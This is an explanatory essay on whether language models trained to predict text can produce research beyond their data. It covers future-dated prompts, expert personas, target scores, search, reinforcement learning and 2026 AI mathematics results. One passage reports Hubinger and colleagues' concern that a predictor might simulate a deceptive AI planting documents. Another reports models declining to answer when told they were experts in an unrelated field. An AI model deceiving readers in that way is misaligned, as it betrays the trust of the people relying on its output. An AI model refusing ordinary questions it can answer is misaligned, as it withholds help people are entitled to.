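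Their main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. Both results came from their first attempt with each prompt. They point out that in the second case the model might have been predicting an article that claims to solve the problem, whether or not the claim is true, rather than making its best attempt at solving it.

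That model had gone through further training. Hubinger and colleagues also tried davinci, a base version of GPT-3. At a temperature of zero, it mostly repeated itself and recited memorised text. It still did not seem to predict a real solution under that title. This is an anecdote about an old model, but it agrees with the Bayesian calculation.

They describe several ways in which a predictor could misread an ambitious prompt.

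| What the predictor may infer | Remedy they consider |
|---|---|
| The document is fiction or a joke | Add more evidence, such as reviews, news reports and signed endorsements |
| Somebody today is pretending to write from the future | Train on text in order of date, or label every text with its true date and web address |
| The text is a prompt that somebody typed | Hope that training leads the model to treat prompts as real observations |
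| An AI wrote it | Describe a world with less advanced AI, or ask for less |

The second problem affects any request for a paper from 2040. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles to be fake when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgments were also erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

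If developers marked every training document with its real web address, a novelist's text could never carry a journal's address, so the address would be strong evidence that a text came from that journal. That would work well for requesting a paper like those a good journal publishes today. But no training document would be dated 2040, so a predictor could handle that date in any way and still predict its training text perfectly. It might forecast the next 14 years of research or treat the date as an error. If it considers only documents that could exist now, a user can get only what someone today could plausibly write.

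Stronger work is also more likely to have been produced by a machine. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would have been outstanding people, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a program. A perfect predictor of text written only by humans would not infer that a machine was the author, but real models are also trained on text that AI systems wrote.

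They consider this dangerous, because the predicted AI might try to deceive its readers. Suppose a predictor assigns a one in 10,000 chance to the existence of a deceptive AI that could plant any document, and a one in a million chance to people solving alignment this year. If a user then supplies a document announcing the solution, the predictor should treat the AI as about 100 times as likely as people to be its source.

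A user also can't safely get a long research programme by feeding each result back into the next prompt. A year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each round makes the situation described in the prompt less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest running many short projects separately, but this doesn't help with problems that need a long chain of ideas.

They recommend making increasingly unlikely requests, measuring the quality of the output, and stopping when it no longer improves. With careful prompts, they hope to get research as good as any conceivable group of people could produce, which is well above what a typical researcher produces. They don't think prompting can safely go beyond this. They also suspect that a model will find it easier to recognise its own text than to write text that passes as real, just as it is easier to check the prime factors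 of a number than to find them. If this also holds for prompts, a model would probably learn to recognise the fake header before it could write the landmark paper.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many users try a modest version of Sutskever's proposal by starting a prompt with a line such as "You are a world-class physics expert". Researchers have tested such personas mostly on models trained to follow instructions. For these models, a persona is partly an instruction about how to answer, so it can affect the answer even if the model doesn't treat it as evidence about a real author.

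*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested profiles, typically about 2,500 words long, that describe how a particular kind of scientist works. Kassis's company publishes the profiles, so it had no obvious interest in finding that they don't work. The table compares his result with those of *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) and *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025).

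| Study | Models | Questions | Effect of an expert persona on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassis | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,488 questions from nine science tests | −0.6 points (between −1.5 and +0.2) |
| Hu and colleagues | Six models | MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a short one |
| Basil and colleagues | Six models | Graduate-level science, engineering and law | No reliable gain, except for one model on one test |
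| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Nine open models | 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics | A gain or no significant change on 78–100% of tasks |

Personas that imply ignorance had a clearer effect. Basil and colleagues told models that they were a layperson, a young child or a toddler, and accuracy often fell. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer about 11 times out of 25 on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that giving a model a name or a favourite colour could lower its score by almost 30 points, so irrelevant details in a description can also affect performance.

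The Bayesian account explains why an ignorant persona lowers scores more than an expert persona raises them. A model trained to be helpful presumably already answers a physics question as someone who knows physics, so calling it an expert adds much less information than calling it a toddler. A base model starts from the mixture of everyone who writes about physics, so it might gain more from being called an expert. These studies didn't test base models.

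A persona can make a model worse at research tasks. Kassis gave Gemini 60 bioinformatics problems with real datasets and tools, and it solved 46.7% with a bioinformatician's profile and 56.7% without it. Much of the difference arose because the model had to reread the long profile at every step, so it ran out of tokens or time more often. In the first of the three runs, 88% of the attempts that finished within the limits succeeded, whether or not the model had the profile.

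Hu and colleagues found that expert personas raised the scores automatic judges gave models for writing and for following a format, but lowered scores for mathematics and coding. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), expert prompts scored slightly higher than plain ones on requests for advice (4.387 against 4.376) and lower on conceptual questions (4.330 against 4.435). *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed and lists invented real-world details as a possible drawback of personas.

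Models also defer to other people's claimed expertise. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), researchers told models that somebody had endorsed a particular answer to an exam question. On medical questions, endorsement of a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by 2 points when the supposed endorser had the least training and by 36 points when it was a board-certified physician. The model treated a credential that anyone could type as good evidence. This kind of mistake would help a user who wanted to fool the model, but here it made the answers worse.

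Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no general improvement over no role. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that 162 personas changed seven models' answers more than rewording "a helpful assistant" did. None of these tests requires knowledge that people don't already have, so they are evidence against role prompts as an easy way to get better answers, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could imagine a scientist better than any real one.

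### Ratings, quality labels and target scores

Labels work better when they appear in the training data and are accurate. Maia-2, a chess network from 2024, receives the players' ratings with each position and predicts the move that a person of that strength would make, including mistakes. It learned how rating relates to play from game records with real ratings.

A model can also infer skill without a label. In 2024, Adam Karvonen trained a small language model on records of chess games and found that he could read an estimate of the players' skill from its internal activity. When a game started with 20 random moves, the model's win rate against a weak chess program fell from about 70% to about 17%, presumably because random moves look like bad play. Karvonen then shifted the internal activity in the direction associated with strong players, which multiplied the win rate by up to 2.6. This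 is good evidence that a base model plays below its ability when the text suggests a weak author. The shift recovered some of the ability that the random moves had hidden, but the win rate stayed below its level in normal games.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues trained small base models on text in which an automatic scorer had marked each passage as good or bad, for example according to whether it was offensive. Prompting the trained models for good text cut the rate of undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. This kind of prompting draws on the better part of what people wrote, and developers can go further by rewarding good outputs directly.

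The closest test of Sutskever's idea comes from models that predict actions in games. For *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a network on recorded games, each labelled with the total score the player went on to get. They then entered a target score and let the network predict the actions. On several tasks, its score closely tracked the target. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, when they set a target above the best recorded score, the network beat that record. So a model trained only to predict can sometimes extrapolate beyond its data, though this was shown only in simple games where a higher score probably meant doing more of the same thing.

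Asking for a high score can also select for luck, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). Suppose half the recorded players take a guaranteed 3 points, and the other half gamble, with a 10% chance of 10 points and a 90% chance of nothing. Everyone who scored 10 gambled, so a perfect predictor asked for 10 points gambles every time and averages 1 point instead of 3.

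A spectacular result in a research paper can come from insight, but also from a small sample, chance or fraud. Prompting a predictor for a paper with a spectacular result makes all of these more likely. A label for research quality would need to reflect whether the finding held up years later, and most papers never get such a check.

### Asking a model to know less

Researchers have also tried the reverse of Sutskever's proposal, asking a model to write as somebody who knows less than it does. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts that told models their knowledge ended at an earlier date. With a cutoff in 2018, for example, a model should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody knew then that the pandemic would delay them to 2021. The table gives the share of answers that changed to fit the earlier date, averaged over two prompts.

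| Model | Direct questions about later facts | Questions affected by a later event |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 14% |
| OpenAI o3 | 89% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 71% |

The models could mostly hold back a fact when a question asked for it directly. They did much worse when the later event only influenced the answer, although the two reasoning models (o3 and R1) did better. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompting a model to recall relevant knowledge before answering also helps, most of all on these indirect questions.

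All these models had gone through further training. A perfect predictor given the opening of a genuine 2018 article would not make these mistakes, since the real author couldn't have known about the pandemic. Real models don't fully separate what an imagined author would know from the other information in their training data. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) therefore used talkie, a model trained only on text written before 1931, instead of asking a modern model to play somebody from that time.

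## What search and reinforcement learning add to a predictor

The AI systems that produced research results in 2026 are text predictors that developers trained further with reinforcement learning and ran with tools such as proof assistants. Their results are evidence about what prediction alone can do only to the extent that the predictor already had the ability to do research before these additions. Search is the simpler addition because it leaves the predictor unchanged.

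### Many attempts and a check

Suppose a predictor solves a problem with probability q on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n, and the first success takes 1/q attempts on average. The table uses attempts of 5,600 tokens, the length of an average paper, and a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens.

| | One success in a thousand | One success in a billion |
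|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed on average | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Attempts for a 90% chance of success | 2,300 | 2.3 billion |
| Average cost of the text | $56 | $56 million |
| Average cost of the checks, if each is a $100,000 experiment | $100 million | $100 trillion |

If checking an answer is free and reliable, a large company could find a correct answer that a predictor produces only about once in a billion attempts, although the search would generate four times as much text as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. If each check requires a laboratory experiment, the same search would cost about as much as the world's annual economic output. Search therefore helps far more in mathematics, where a reader can check a proof, than in medicine.

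An unreliable check also fails when good papers are rare. If reviewers accept every good paper and 1% of bad ones, and one paper in a thousand is good, they accept about ten bad papers for every good one. If one in a billion is good, they accept about ten million bad papers for every good one. Most accepted papers will be good only if the check accepts bad papers at a lower rate than the predictor produces good ones.

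Checking partial work greatly reduces the number of attempts a search needs. If a proof needs three ideas and the predictor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each, it will find all three together about once in a billion attempts. If each right idea could be recognised as it appeared, the search would need only about 3,000 attempts. A proof assistant can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards the theorem. Judging that requires a value function, which estimates how well an unfinished attempt is going.

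### What reinforcement learning does to the probabilities

In the usual method for mathematics and programming, the model makes several attempts at each training problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common version, gives each attempt the weight

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

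If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem (Cai, Fang et al., 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success.

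The ideal formula for reward training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β). If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, training raises the odds of a right answer but leaves the right answers' probabilities relative to one another unchanged. As the penalty β shrinks to zero, the model's output becomes the same as sampling the original predictor until an answer passes the check. In this ideal case, reinforcement learning finds nothing that search couldn't find, but the trained model no longer needs to search.

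Real training could do more, because the same network attempts every problem. Training on problems it sometimes solves can change how it attempts problems it has never solved, and each round of training starts from the changed network. Researchers disagree about how much this happens.

### Comparing base and trained models over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the same prompts to base models and to versions of them trained with reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any of up to 1,024 attempts succeeded. The trained models were well ahead on the first attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one base model solved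 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in October 2026 on 120 AIME problems. The table gives the share of problems solved in each study.

| Model and test | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Trained, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH (Yue and colleagues) | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
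| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 (Yue and colleagues) | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.3% | 19.8% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME (Zhang and colleagues) | 19.8% | 28.3% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of the six it solved. The samples are small, but the results were similar in programming, where guessing rarely works.

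They conclude that the base models were already capable of the trained models' reasoning. This claim is meaningful only if the number of attempts is limited, since they acknowledge that random tokens would eventually spell out any solution. They tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would change the result.

Yue and colleagues found one method that beat the base model at every number of attempts, which was training a model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This is prediction training on better text, so the result supports the view that a predictor's ability depends on what it learns to predict. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, which partly accounts for the better text.

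### Gains beyond the base model

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, replied with a task that the training text could hardly have covered. They invented a programming syntax for puzzles based on Manufactoria, an online game about sorting robots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from one family.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model only for complete solutions to programming puzzles, and the model learned nothing. They then rewarded it for each test case its programs passed, and after this warm-up they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

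The 12,800 failures imply an original success rate below about one in 4,000, so a longer search might still have found some solutions. But reinforcement learning raised the rate to near certainty on puzzles outside the training set, which is good evidence that it can build a procedure the starting model almost never used. Partial credit was essential, though, and a search that kept the best partial programs and improved them would also have benefited from it. The starting model had also been through further training, so it wasn't a pure predictor.

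In most settings of *OMEGA* (2025), a similar test with families of mathematical problems, the skills models gained from reinforcement learning didn't extend to problems that needed a new strategy, and accuracy on those problems stayed near zero.

Cai and colleagues report gains beyond the base model. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied new text, this experiment can't show that rewards alone create ability.

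*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that counting right answers hides improvement in the reasoning that leads to them, and proposes a score that takes the reasoning into account. The hand checks by Yue and colleagues partly answer this objection, but they covered only a few problems.

### How a small change can bring out an ability

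Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a small model knew before reinforcement learning. They replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with scrambled symbols. The model had either to compute the result of a chain of operations, which suits working forwards, or to find the starting number that gives a known result, which suits working backwards.

In one experiment, some copies of a model trained on forward solutions, some on backward solutions and some on both, and then all went through reinforcement learning on longer problems. Copies trained on both methods reached at least 95% accuracy, mainly because they learned which method to use for each problem. Copies trained only on the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and those trained only on the backward method at about 50%. None of these came up with the method it lacked. The copies also became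 more reliable at the methods they had been trained on, but only if the reinforcement learning used harder problems than those in the worked solutions.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that the same model got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each one within 64 sampled attempts. Much longer training produced a modest further gain in reasoning, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

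To find which tokens account for the trained model's advantage, Zhang and colleagues let the 4-billion-parameter base model write, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on single attempts. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. But adding "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model rechecks its work, cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the benefit depended on which words were added and where.

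Given 256 attempts, this combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be due to chance. If it is real, the trained model makes better choices than its own results over many attempts suggest, because reinforcement learning also made its attempts more alike.

This evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning on small models mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce. That supports the claim that a predictor already has the ability, at least for competition mathematics. It doesn't settle the question for the leading commercial systems, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning.

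### Sampling a base model differently

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning without training or a checker. Their method, power sampling, sharpens a predictor's probabilities over whole answers by raising each answer's probability to the fourth power, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens them one token at a time.

The difference matters when a likely first step can lead to several solutions. Suppose a predictor writes solution A 40% of the time and solutions B1 and B2 30% of the time each, and B1 and B2 share a first step.

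| Solution | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature (0.25) | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| B1 | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| B2 | 30% | 42% | 19% |

A low temperature favours the first step shared by B1 and B2, because 60% of solutions begin with it, whereas power sampling favours A, the most likely complete solution. Exact power sampling would require the probability of every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new text. It repeats this many times as the answer grows.

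The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and the science test GPQA. Their reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
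| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Most of the gain came from lowering the temperature, and power sampling added a little more. Power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and by the paper's formula this multiple grows with the length of the answer.

The method worked less well on harder problems. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised a 4-billion-parameter base model's score on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME it gave no consistent gain, and more answers ended in repetition or without a final result.

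Power sampling needs no checker, so in principle it could apply to research questions whose answers nobody can check. But like sampling at a low temperature, it reinforces mistakes that most authors share, so it could make a predictor more careful without making it more original.

### What the systems of 2026 have achieved

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science.

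OpenAI estimated that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. If failures used as much compute as successes, that comes to about 32 hours per group of results. Either figure is far too small for a search over a billion attempts, so the system must have had a reasonable chance of success per attempt on the problems it solved.

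Mathematicians have checked only part of the work. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs without a Lean version.

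A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the claim and that the result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in the literature. Readability is a separate problem. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician for Information Age, quotes a senior colleague of the author who found one of the new manuscripts so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

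Even if half of the unverified results fail, the rest would be strong evidence that a system built on a text predictor can produce new and correct findings where text suffices. They would be much weaker evidence about what prediction alone can do. An informative test would compare the model with and without reinforcement learning on the same 4,000 problems, with the same number of attempts and the same proof assistant. OpenAI hasn't named the model or published its prompts, and nobody outside the company can run the base version on these problems.

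The manuscripts also bear on whether AI can choose research questions. Several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of the questions itself. These questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this, Infobae reports. If the model did pose them, it did a part of research that published papers record poorly. It may also have had help from other people's work. Two mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas for an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. OpenAI denied it.

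Agents have done less well at research whose results can't be easily checked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they are consistent with search depending on easy checks, since a program can tell whether code runs, while judging whether a paper answers its question takes an expert. They don't show whether a better predictor would have had that judgement, because these agents had also gone through reinforcement learning.

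### Sutskever's later view

In November 2025, Sutskever was less optimistic about real models than he had been in 2023. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

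Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks current models resemble the first. He suspects developers base reinforcement learning tasks on the tests they want high scores on, which would make the scores a poor guide to other work.

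His explanation also applies to prediction training. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text a model is trained on and knows much less, but understands it more deeply. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so quickly, but it can hardly explain why they learn mathematics and programming well, because both are recent. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning than models do.

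This is consistent with Sutskever's 2023 argument that predicting text well requires understanding the reality behind it. His later argument is about how far real training gets toward that with finite data. He still described pre-training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". When Patel asked whether a model could learn something like a value function from text, Sutskever said that it could, but that this wasn't certain.

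His evidence was informal and came before the mathematical results of 2026, which suggest that ability can carry over from competition problems to open ones. Those results don't refute him, because automatic checking makes 10,000 hours of practice easiest to supply in mathematics. A better test would use a field where developers had provided no practice tasks and a model had to rely on what it had learned from text.
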